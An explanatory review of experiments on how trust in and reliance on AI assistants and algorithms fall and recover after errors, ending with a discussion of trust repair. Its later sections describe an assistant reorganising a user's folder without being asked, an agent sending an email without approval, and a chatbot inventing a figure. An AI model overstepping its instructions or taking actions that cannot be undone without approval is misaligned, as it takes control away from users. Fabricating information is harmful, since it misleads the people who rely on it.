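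To a risk-neutral bidder, who cares only about average winnings, a chance to win $0.50 with a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 0.90 × $0.50 = $0.45.

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Risk-neutral value | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Bids fell as errors increased, but much less than the tool's value did. Each extra error lowered the tool's value by 5 cents and the average bid by only about 1.5 cents. The drop in bids from one error to three was fairly clear (p = 0.009). The drop from three to five was less certain, because its p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. A two-sided test would give about 0.055.

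The bids were also low overall, probably in part because success depended on participants' own instructions. A tool that works nine times in ten with somebody else's wording may work less often with theirs. But that alone would not explain why the bids fell so slowly. If people had expected to do 60% as well as the imaginary user, they would have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents.

The pattern looks more like that of people who started with their own opinion and only partly changed it after ten examples. By the counting rule above, someone who initially put her chance of success at 38%, and gave that guess the weight of 23 results, would have bid 27, 24 and 21 cents. This is only one explanation that fits the averages. Dislike of risk or the effort of writing instructions may also have lowered the bids.

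No group saw the tool succeed ten times out of ten, so the experiment cannot show how much the first error lowered bids. If people who had seen no errors would have bid about 29 cents, the first error lowered bids no more than later ones did, but if they would have bid 40 cents, it lowered bids more than the next four combined. No group watched a human make the same mistakes either, so the results do not show whether people would have been more lenient with a human designer.

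Anthis and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether it matters which tasks an AI gets wrong, since AI systems often fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. They expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage than failures on complex ones, as earlier studies of people's accuracy estimates had suggested. The AI made its errors on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, in half of the groups and on the most complex diagrams in the other half.

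The type of diagram made little difference to bids. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16) and did not grow with more errors. Questionnaires answered before and after the task showed that errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so the type of diagram again affected stated opinion but hardly affected paid behaviour.

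The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Among them, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. They also bid about 9 cents less than people who frequently read or watch AI-related content and saw the same five easy errors. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. People who know little about AI may still expect it to find the same things easy as they do, which could explain the result.

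### How quickly beliefs follow the evidence

The diagram experiment measured bids only after participants had seen all ten attempts, while *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed people's beliefs one result at a time. Its 240 American participants were given ten grammar checks, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, and could answer each item themselves or let an AI assistant answer. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions.

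After each item, participants saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer. They then stated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time. This produced 7,200 decisions with a stated belief before each one.

To judge whether people changed their minds by the right amount, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held her first guess. They asked participants before each task what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80 and says that one wrong answer would take her to 60 is treating her guess as worth three results, because 80 × 3/4 = 60. Her estimate should then change after each result by

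(result − current estimate) / (n + t),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the weight of her first guess, and t is the number of results so far, including the new one. This is the counting rule again, in a form that covers successes as well as failures.

On average, people moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as the rule required, with a standard error of 0.06. Other ways of handling doubtful answers gave 0.47 to 0.49. If the user with nine successes in ten moved half as far as the rule required after a failure, her estimate would be about 0.86 instead of 0.82. That is almost exactly her break-even point without an undo function, so she might easily go on delegating when, under the rule, she should stop.

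The estimate of one half is less certain than its standard error suggests. It depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions, and many of those answers failed the researchers' quality checks. The strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the changes in belief. Any noise left in the answers would by itself push the estimate below 1. The estimate also averages reactions to successes and failures, so it does not show whether people responded to each in the same proportion.

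Even so, it fits poorly with the idea that people's opinion of an AI collapses after a mistake. A modest change in belief can still accompany a large change in behaviour when the choice is all or nothing, as it was in 2015.

Biswas and colleagues also found that when a participant's stated belief in the assistant was 10 points higher, the odds that she let it answer were about 20% higher. The table shows how often, by this estimate, someone who starts with a 50% chance of delegating would delegate after her belief had fallen.

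| Fall in belief | Example | Chance of delegating the next item |
|---|---|---|
| None | No failure | 50% |
| 4 points | 9-of-10 record, half-sized step | 48% |
| 8 points | 9-of-10 record, full step | 46% |
| 45 points | First guess worth one result, full step | 31% |

On these numbers, few people with real experience of the assistant would change their next decision after a single failure. The break-even calculation implies a sudden switch, but both can be true because people have different break-even points, and an average over many sudden switches looks like a smooth decline.

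The table probably overstates the effect of a fall in belief, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who generally likes AI may both report higher beliefs and delegate more. With belief held constant, being 10 points more confident in one's own ability went with about 14% lower odds of delegating.

### Whether an error in one task affects others

If a failure changes a user's opinion of the whole assistant, she may stop delegating jobs it does well. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a person who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. The researchers conclude that people carry one general impression of an assistant from task to task.

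Some of this may only show that optimistic people stay optimistic. Within the same person, the link between the two beliefs nearly disappeared (0.4 points instead of 3, and not significant), though this is a weak test because there were only two observations per person. The assistant's actual accuracy is a better guide to cause and effect, because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks. Each 10 points of accuracy in one task raised the first guess in the next by about 0.9 points, so moving from the worst task to the best would raise it by about 5 points, a real but small spillover.

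People also seem able to limit their distrust to the type of input that caused it. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that when a system gave misleading confidence levels for one type of input, users trusted it less for that type. It also found that as few as five such cases, particularly confident wrong answers, notably reduced trust. A user whose assistant mishandled one kind of file may well become wary about that kind first.

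### Experiments that isolate a single error

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) compares one error with none, which the diagram experiment did not do. Its 364 participants imagined being either a military operator or a moderator protecting children on social media. They saw 14 images that an AI had classified, said whether they agreed with each classification, and then learned the right answer. The AI made no mistakes for some participants and exactly one for the rest, on the first image, the last image or a random one in between.

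Every mistake was a false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous. The researchers chose severe and mild false alarms using ratings of their seriousness from an earlier group of 117 people. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

| Position of the one error | Trust after a severe error | Trust after a mild error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
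| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |

People who saw no errors gave average trust ratings of 3.40 in the groups labelled "severe" and 3.26 in those labelled "mild". Since neither saw a mistake, the gap of 0.14 probably reflects chance. Compared with the midpoint of those averages, 3.33, one mild error lowered trust by less than 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. One severe error lowered it by about 0.3 to 0.6. The largest drop, about one standard deviation, followed a severe error on the last image.

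A single mistake can matter a good deal if it is severe. In every group that saw an error, the AI got 13 of 14 images right, so the counting rule would give the same estimate for all of them. The severity of the error made the difference, much as a more damaging failure raises a user's break-even point. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that severe late errors damaged trust in the military setting but not on social media. Compared with no errors, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 points on social media. The drop on social media was not significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but it was not small. There was no sign in a direct test that the setting changed the combined effect of severity and timing (p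 = 0.58).

The experiment measured trust, not reliance. Participants did not choose whether to use the AI again and lost nothing through its mistake, and the experiment included no human classifier for comparison. Daschner and Obermaier's forecasting experiment, described earlier, measured behaviour after one observed result and included a human adviser, but all of its advisers were wrong by some amount. None of these experiments combines a single error, an error-free group, a human comparison and a measure of behaviour, so the size of aversion after one error remains unknown.

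The evidence on the timing of the error is mixed. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which people used a predictive algorithm that made a substantial error. An error at the start reduced reliance substantially and for longer, while an error after extended use had a smaller, temporary effect. The counting rule predicts this pattern, because an early error comes when the record is short. Freel's participants, however, punished a severe error most when it came last.

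The difference may come from when the researchers measured the reaction. Freel's participants rated their trust straight after the last image, so those who had just seen a severe error had no later successes to weigh against it. Those who saw the error on the first image had since seen the tool get 13 images right. Some said the correct answers had changed their minds, although others in the military setting remained wary. A rating taken just after a failure may therefore exaggerate its effect on someone who keeps using the tool, depending on how reliance recovers.

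Trust also appears to drop briefly after an error during ordinary use. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people trusted an AI and it did worse than they would have done themselves, their trust and accuracy fell on the next task, even though trust generally rose over time as people saw the AI perform well. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomly assign bad results, but it suggests that a single such error affects what people do next.

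*When Algorithms Err* found that the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Control lets people limit the harm from any one error, so delegation becomes worthwhile at a lower level of reliability. In the break-even example, this makes an early failure less likely to push a new user's estimate of reliability below the break-even point.

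## Whether reliance recovers with further use

Most of the experiments described so far measured behaviour only once, so they cannot show whether a fall in reliance after a failure lasts for one task or for good. In the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, people watched the model, made their choice and could not change it later.

To observe a recovery in reliance, researchers have to keep people working with a system after it fails. Outside the laboratory, users can quit, and those who do see none of the system's later successes. How a study keeps people in contact with the system therefore matters as much as how many rounds it runs.

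### One bad forecast followed by good ones

The simplest test is to follow a single bad failure with good performance. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) had 87 people in the United Kingdom imagine that they ran a city's flood protection. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's next high or low point, saw an adviser's forecast and could then change their own. They learned the true level after every round and lost money for each centimetre of error.

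The adviser was called "an algorithm" for 42 participants and "an expert" for the other 45, but both groups received the same numbers. The advice in the first round was so wrong that anyone who followed it lost 30% of the initial stake. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

The researchers expected the algorithm to lose more weight than the expert between the first and second rounds, but they found almost no difference. The estimate was 0.01 in the algorithm's favour in one analysis and 0.08 against it in another that accounted for people's initial expectations. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that people reacted equally. The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate runs from about −0.33 to 0.18, and the average weight on advice was only 0.36, so the study could have missed a large penalty for the algorithm.

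From the second round to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice grew by 0.28 to 0.32 more than the weight on the expert's. The interval for the larger figure is again wide, from about 0.02 to 0.62. Nine good forecasts should restore trust in the expert as much as in the algorithm, so they don't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to people forgetting old errors and returning to their original belief that algorithms forecast better. Their questionnaire gives this little support, because participants did not initially expect more of the algorithm than of the expert.

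Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods next to every forecast, so they could compare the one bad result with a longer record. That may be why this experiment found no lasting damage from an early error, whereas *When Algorithms Err* found that an error at the start had the longest-lasting effect.

### Choosing again in every round

In two experiments, people chose in each round whether to delegate the task. In one of them, reported in *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time* (Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider, 2022), 474 people bet on crowdfunding projects. In each of seven rounds, they divided 120 points among three projects or let an algorithm do it, and they won or lost points depending on whether each prediction was right. After each round, they learned their own winnings and how the algorithm would have done, even if they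 hadn't used it.

The researchers also varied the terms on which people could use the algorithm. The table shows how often each group delegated at the beginning and end.

| Terms of use | Delegated in rounds 1–2 | Delegated in rounds 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 50% | 67% |
| Small fee for each use | 33% | 51% |
| Small bonus for each use | 60% | 73% |
| Could adjust the algorithm's bets slightly | 58% | 74% |
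| Told that earlier users had earned more | 73% | 77% |

Delegation rose significantly in every group except the last, which had started high. But it dipped in all five groups in the fourth round, which Freisinger and colleagues attribute to people noticing the algorithm's first mistakes in the preceding rounds. They estimate that the odds of a person delegating were about 36% lower if the algorithm had erred in the previous round, and rose about 31% with each round. Someone with an even chance of delegating would drop to about 39% after an error, and two rounds of the upward trend would more than make up for the drop.

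Their model includes only the immediate effect of an error, so it cannot show whether a direct effect lasted longer. An error could still have a lasting indirect effect, because people who had delegated in one round had 2.3 times the odds of delegating in the next. Someone who declined because of an error was therefore also less likely to delegate in the following round.

In the other experiment, the algorithm kept making mistakes throughout. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, had 143 German students predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Students earned 50 cents for each correct forecast. They could make the forecast themselves or leave it to an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time, whereas guessing was right about half the time. Always delegating would have earned €14 on average, compared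 with €10 for always guessing. After each round, students saw the result, their earnings so far and what the algorithm alone would have earned.

Few students delegated at first. The number using the algorithm fell from 41 in the second round to 27 in the third, a dip the researchers do not link to particular errors. The average share using it rose from 25% in the first five rounds to 42% in the next five and 46% in the five after that, then levelled off at 51% over the last twenty. Reliance doubled even though the algorithm was wrong 30% of the time, which means students saw about 12 mistakes in 40 rounds.

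Even so, students still decided against the algorithm about half the time in the last rounds. Between the first five rounds and the last five, 79 students increased their use of it, 17 decreased it and 47 did not change. Filiz and colleagues conclude that experience corrects people's overconfidence in their own forecasts, but that some people remain reluctant to use the algorithm regardless of results.

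The two experiments show that reliance can still grow after an early dip, as long as people keep seeing good results. Neither shows recovery in the strict sense, because participants had no established habit of delegating that an error could break.

### When reliance did not come back

Repeated use didn't always help. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an unaided opponent. In each round they picked a move, saw what an algorithm recommended, and kept or changed their choice. They could tell from the outcome how the choice they rejected would have done.

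When the recommendation differed from their first choice, players rejected it 49% of the time in the first half of the game and 51% in the second. But two groups of players moved further apart as the game went on. The half who rejected advice most did so in 51% of rounds, and the other half in 20%. Players who had seen more bad recommendations in the first 20 rounds tended to reject more advice later (a correlation of 0.31). Those who had seen more good recommendations early tended to rely on the advice more.

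Accepting or rejecting advice also made players more likely to do the same in the next round. When the advice contradicted their first choice, players who accepted it rejected advice 26% of the time in the next round, compared with 72% for players who rejected it. Some of this gap exists because certain people dislike taking advice at all, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared each player's own decisions across rounds. After overruling the algorithm and losing, players overruled it again 58% of the time. They turned against the advice most sharply when they had followed it, lost, and seen that their own first choice would have won.

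The algorithm's advantage was hard to notice in this game. A player who always followed it would have won about 35% of rounds instead of 31%, or about two extra wins in 50. The advantage was much larger for the students forecasting share prices.

Reliance should also not recover if the system stays bad. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (Chacon, Reyes and Kausel, 2025), 427 people across two studies forecast exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days outside the laboratory, with inaccurate advice from an algorithm or a human. The engineers' use of the inaccurate algorithm declined significantly, a trend that differed from the non-engineers'. The decline was reasonable, since the advice deserved little weight. Engineers may be quicker to learn that an algorithm is poor, but these studies can't show whether they would return as quickly to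 one that had improved.

*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, also followed people over time. According to Gill and colleagues, it found that reliance on algorithmic advice in financial forecasting fell faster after errors than reliance on human advice did. So not all of the longer studies agree with the findings of Leffrang's ten-round study.

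### Confidently wrong answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* provides the clearest evidence of a lasting loss, using a simulated question-answering system. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had only the confidence figure to go on.

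The system was normally right 70% of the time and showed lower confidence when it was wrong. After ten such rounds, it gave some participants several wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal. The table compares groups by how many of these confidently wrong answers they saw.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgments up to round 40 | Correct judgments after round 40 |
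|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After round 40, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers were still betting 1.5 cents less than people who had seen none, and the gap had not narrowed. By then, they were nearly as good as the others at judging when to believe the system. After a single confidently wrong answer, bets fell by about half a cent, which could have been chance (p = 0.24).

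When the system was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind, which it had handled well.

These bets measure something slightly different from reliance, because a participant could also win by betting that an answer was wrong. A low bet shows that participants doubted their own judgment of the system, which may explain why bets stayed low here while delegation recovered in the crowdfunding experiment. A run of confident mistakes discredited the only signal participants had for when to be careful. Sessions also averaged less than seven minutes, so the "lasting" effect was observed for only a few minutes. The researchers note that real users have longer gaps between uses, which might weaken strong feelings of trust or distrust.

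### Chatbots and robots

More recent work with real chatbots provides more evidence on how reliance falls than on whether it recovers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on a chatbot's advice from the first round (83% in one experiment), and repeated interaction hardly increased their reliance. In one condition, participants learned that the chatbot had argued for a false answer in four consecutive rounds. Reliance fell to a level not clearly above chance (21%) only among those who got this feedback and were already very confident in their own answers.

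The researchers conclude that people cut their reliance on the chatbot only if they learn the true answers. An experiment that shows the true answer after every round therefore exaggerates how often people would cut their reliance when they aren't shown the answers.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) comes closer to measuring a recovery. Its 38 participants rated their trust in a robot nine times, and the robot broke that trust just before the fifth rating. Trust dropped and then began to rise again, whether or not the robot explained itself. By the ninth rating, people who had received an explanation averaged 7.89, nearly their earlier level, while the others averaged 6.21, a significant difference (p = 0.026). This suggests that an explanation can speed up the return of trust. But the groups were small, and the researchers compared ratings, not decisions to use the robot again.

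### What a user who quits never sees

The counting rule from the previous section shows how much quitting can matter. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 95% of its tasks, saving 10 minutes each time, and wastes 60 minutes whenever it fails. It is worth keeping, since the average gain is 10 × 0.95 − 60 × 0.05 = 6.5 minutes per task. New users guess that it is 90% reliable, give that guess the weight of one result, and stop once their estimate drops below the break-even point of about 0.86. After s successes and one failure, a user's estimate is

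(0.90 + s) / (s + 2).

This reaches the break-even point only if s is at least 6, so anyone whose first failure comes within the first six tasks will quit. About 26% of users (1 − 0.95⁶) would therefore give up an assistant that would have served them well. If the very first task failed, six successes in a row would bring a user back to the break-even point. This assistant would deliver them 74% of the time, but the user would have quit before seeing them.

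An undo function that cuts the time lost to a failure to 20 minutes reduces the number of successes needed from six to two. Only about 10% of users would then quit over a first failure.

The resulting mistakes are mostly underestimates. A user who overrates a bad assistant keeps using it and discovers the error, but one who underrates a good assistant stops using it, so nothing corrects her view. Many users could thus end up too pessimistic about assistants even if each weighed the evidence sensibly.

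Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model a related problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). A decision maker supervises a machine that recommends, for example, whether to perform a biopsy, and she learns whether it was right only if she performs one. They show that she may never make up her mind about the machine, regularly overruling it without ever ignoring it completely. In some cases she may also come to believe wrongly that it is better than she is. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both work, notes that overruling a machine therefore does not necessarily mean distrusting it.

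Most of the multi-round experiments removed this obstacle. Participants could decline to follow the algorithm, but they went on seeing how it did.

| Experiment | What participants could refuse | What they saw anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Leffrang and colleagues | Changing their forecast | The advice and the true water level |
| Freisinger and colleagues | Delegating the round | How the algorithm would have done |
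| Filiz and colleagues | Delegating the round | What always delegating would have earned |
| Gill and colleagues | Changing their move | How each choice would have done |
| *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* | Betting anything on their judgment | Whether the system was right |

The rise in delegation in the crowdfunding and share-price experiments is therefore probably an upper estimate of the rise among users who are free to leave. An assistant could imitate these conditions by listing the changes it would make, without making them. The user who has forbidden her assistant to reorganise folders could then still see whether its suggestions had become sensible, and a bad suggestion would do no harm.

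Requiring people to use AI can also raise their later use without improving their judgment. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants who had to complete some tasks with AI used it more on later tasks than a control group did. Having to work alone first did not make people use it less. People generally thought easy tasks were quicker to do by themselves, but those who had used AI were less likely to agree. The experiment did not involve errors, but it suggests that some of the increase in other multi-round studies may come from habit.

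### Who is left to measure

When people can leave, those who remain are no longer typical of the original group, so their average reliance can be higher even if nobody relies on the assistant more. Suppose half of 100 users give an assistant 80% of their files and the other half give it 20%. After a failure, all the light users quit and the heavy users carry on as before. Average reliance rises from 50% to 80% among active users but falls to 40% across all 100 people. A company that tracks only active users would see a strong recovery even though overall reliance had fallen.

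The same problem can arise within an experiment if people who dislike the algorithm drop out. The risk is greater in a nine-day study than in a seven-minute one. The safest remedy is to count everyone who started and record those who stopped using the system as no longer relying on it.

Interviews with current users need the same caution. Participants in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) generally kept using AI after mistakes, even consequential ones, if they felt it let them do more. One quoted attitude was "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Among those who kept using AI was an American medical student who had asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. A German lawyer kept using chatbots for translation in her practice, although she found it hard to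 tell their wrong answers from correct ones.

These accounts show that some people treat an AI as an unreliable but useful tool, and that a failure changes little for them. They do not show how common that attitude is among people who have seen an AI fail, because those who stopped using AI after a bad experience are less likely to appear in a study of how people use it.

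## How a failed unrequested action differs from a wrong forecast

In most of the experiments described so far, people agreed to hear an answer and the answer was wrong. The assistant that broke its user's script fixed the file as she asked, but broke the script by doing something she hadn't asked for. Her case differs from the forecasting experiments in four ways. The assistant had already acted, it went beyond its instruction, she can do more than keep or drop it, and her alternative may be to do the work herself instead of using another forecaster.

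### An action that has already taken effect

Someone who gets bad advice can spot the mistake and ignore it, but the assistant acted before the user with the folder could stop it. She may spend an hour working out why the script fails before she suspects the assistant, and then she has to check what else it moved. She also had no part in the move, which may matter for trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study of 248 people who used an AI agent for jobs such as booking flights and making payments. Their trust depended on the quality of the agent's plan and on how involved they were in carrying it out.

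In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) compared reactions to advice and action from the same system. They had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw and rate it from 1 to 5 after each one. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read and write files and send messages from the user's computer.

| Job | Stakes | How well it went | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
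|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. They wanted approval significantly more for the email than for any other job. The submission check had higher stakes but caused no such reaction, probably because the agent only named a file, which the student could check before acting.

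Students also thought the email was the job that went worst, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the message. Everyone did the jobs in the same order, and no group used a version of the agent that showed a preview. Still, the very large gap in how much students wanted to approve the agent's work suggests that people react more strongly to an action they can't take back than to advice they can weigh. Moving a folder falls between the two, since outsiders don't see it and a backup may reverse it.

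### Going beyond the instruction

The students had told the agent to send the email, so they were objecting to a requested action that lacked a final check. The schedule job is closer to the folder example. The agent answered but also wrote an unrequested file to the student's directory, which 8 of the 20 students said surprised them. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the file. But ratings of trust and the wish for approval were about the same as for the other jobs. An unrequested action that breaks nothing may therefore have little effect on either, although this sample is too small to rule out a moderate one.

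Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" for the feeling that an agent did something competently but should have asked first. They distinguish it from automation surprise, which Sarter and Woods described among pilots whose cockpit systems took correct but unexpected actions. They also cite work by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people can resist delegation when the system starts it, but feel more in control when they start it themselves.

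The user whose folder the assistant tidied can complain that her script broke and that the assistant never asked. Better tidying would remove only the first complaint. A wrong forecast gives people only the first kind of complaint, so this difference also pushes towards a stronger reaction. Because the assistant fixed the file correctly, that reaction is aimed at what it does unasked.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

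Research on trust between people suggests why the second complaint might do more harm. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes trust in someone's competence, meaning the skills a job requires, from trust in their integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. People generally infer little about ability from one poor performance, because they believe a competent person can have a bad day, but they infer a lot about integrity from a single dishonest act, because they believe only a dishonest person acts dishonestly.

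Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that an accountant is competent, and that competent accountants get one return in 10 wrong while incompetent ones get four in 10 wrong. After one wrong return, she should still be 69% sure, because

(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.69.

Now suppose she is 90% sure that the accountant is honest, and that honest accountants falsify one return in 1,000 while dishonest ones falsify one in 10. By the same calculation, after one falsified return she is only 8% sure that the accountant is honest.

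Kim and colleagues tested how the two kinds of failure affect trust repair by having 200 students play managers hiring a tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter mentioned a report that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised or denied it. An apology generally worked better for the supposed lack of knowledge and a denial for the supposed dishonesty. This pattern appeared in ratings of her integrity, students' willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in ratings of her competence.

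In a second study with 444 students, an official ruling then cleared the applicant or confirmed her guilt, and the difference between the two kinds of failure remained. Neither response seemed to fully restore trust to the level reported by a separate group who rated the applicant before hearing the accusation.

The tax return was the same in every version, so a manager's willingness to trust the applicant depended partly on which explanation she heard for the act. An assistant's overreach is at least as open to interpretation.

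### Tests with robots

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) compared reactions to a robot's apparent mistake and its deliberate act. In their study, 82 people played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot, which promised not to use a power that froze its opponent's spaceship and then used it. The robot told some players that it had hit the wrong button, and celebrated in front of the others. At their first chance to freeze the robot in return, 21.4% of the players who had heard about the wrong button did so, compared with 45.0% of those who had heard it celebrate. The groups did not differ significantly at their two later chances. Freezing the robot in return measures revenge more than reliance.

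*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of an assistant tidying a folder unasked than a broken promise in a game does, because its machine did harm while pursuing a shared goal. In a simulated military mission, 44 students followed a partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, whose job was to steer them around explosives. After an explosion just ahead of them, the partner said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student did one mission with each explanation and rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points.

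| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence (caring about the student's interests) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

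When students heard that their partner had made an error, its benevolence rating recovered almost completely, but its ability rating stayed a full point below where it started. Hearing that it had made a choice lowered its benevolence rating even further than the explosion had. The robot and the soldier received similar ratings, although with 22 students in each group the study could have missed a modest difference.

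Two publications from the US Air Force Research Laboratory suggest the opposite. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) found that, for both human and robot partners, failures of ability lowered people's ratings of ability the most, while failures of benevolence and integrity did not differ in their effects. The laboratory's final report on a wider set of studies (AFRL, 2021) also describes failures of performance as having much stronger effects than the other kinds, and adds that perceived trustworthiness fell more for robots than for humans after some failures.

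The conflict may come from when trust was measured. Kox and colleagues found similar falls in trust right after the explosion, when nobody yet knew its cause, and trust in the two missions diverged only after students heard the explanation. Their result therefore concerns how easily trust returns, and it could hold even if a plain failure of ability causes a larger drop at first.

### Which kind an honest overreach resembles

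According to Fuoli et al., an integrity violation in research on trust repair usually means deliberately abusing someone's trust for personal gain. The assistant had nothing to gain from reorganising the folder. It was wrong that the files could safely be moved, which looks like a failure of competence.

But Kim and colleagues use a broader definition. Many users would expect an assistant to follow the principle "Leave alone what I didn't mention," and this assistant did not. It also made a decision, much like the robot that put speed ahead of safety. In a review of trust in robots, Esterwood and Robert (2022) suggest that a robot that acts directly against a person's desires might violate benevolence, a type of trust violation that research on robots had not explicitly examined at the time. The user with the folder had expressed no wish about it, so this category would fit better if she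 had told the assistant to leave it alone.

The cause of the overreach therefore matters. If the assistant misread "fix the file" as including the folder, most people would call that incompetence. If it understood the instruction but guessed that she would welcome some tidying, it misjudged what it may decide for her. The second case is harder because it involves no bad intent but still resembles the choice explanation, which repaired trust poorly.

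A single overreach of this sort can also be strong evidence of an assistant's habits. Suppose the user is 90% sure that her assistant normally stays within its instructions. Suppose also that such an assistant oversteps in one task in 100, while one with a habit of tidying oversteps in one in three. After one unrequested reorganisation, the same calculation as for the accountant shows that she should be only 21% sure that her assistant normally stays within its instructions. She has good reason to expect more unrequested tidying, but no reason to think that the assistant is dishonest or bad at fixing files.

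Users may not reason this way. *Responsible (use of) AI* notes that researchers do not yet know whether people attribute an AI's behaviour to good intentions or to its programming. According to Kox and colleagues, Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from a series of experiments that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their results. If so, the user will give the assistant little credit for meaning well, and her reaction will depend heavily on how much trouble the broken script caused her. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* reports that a competence failure in one area can also lead people to doubt a system's integrity in another.

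### What can repair the damage

An honest assistant can't deny that it rearranged a folder, and the user can see the change anyway. Leaving the change out of its report is in effect silence, which is also a poor option. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies in which declining to comment was a suboptimal response to both kinds of failure, because it neither addresses guilt, as a denial does, nor promises improvement, as an apology does.

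The evidence on explanations is awkward for honest developers because blaming outside factors sometimes repairs trust better than accepting fault. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) summarises work by Kim and Song, who found that blaming outside factors worked better for machine-like agents, while accepting blame worked better for human-like ones. The assistant could truthfully say that the script relied on fixed file locations, but the user could fairly reply that nobody had asked the assistant to move the files.

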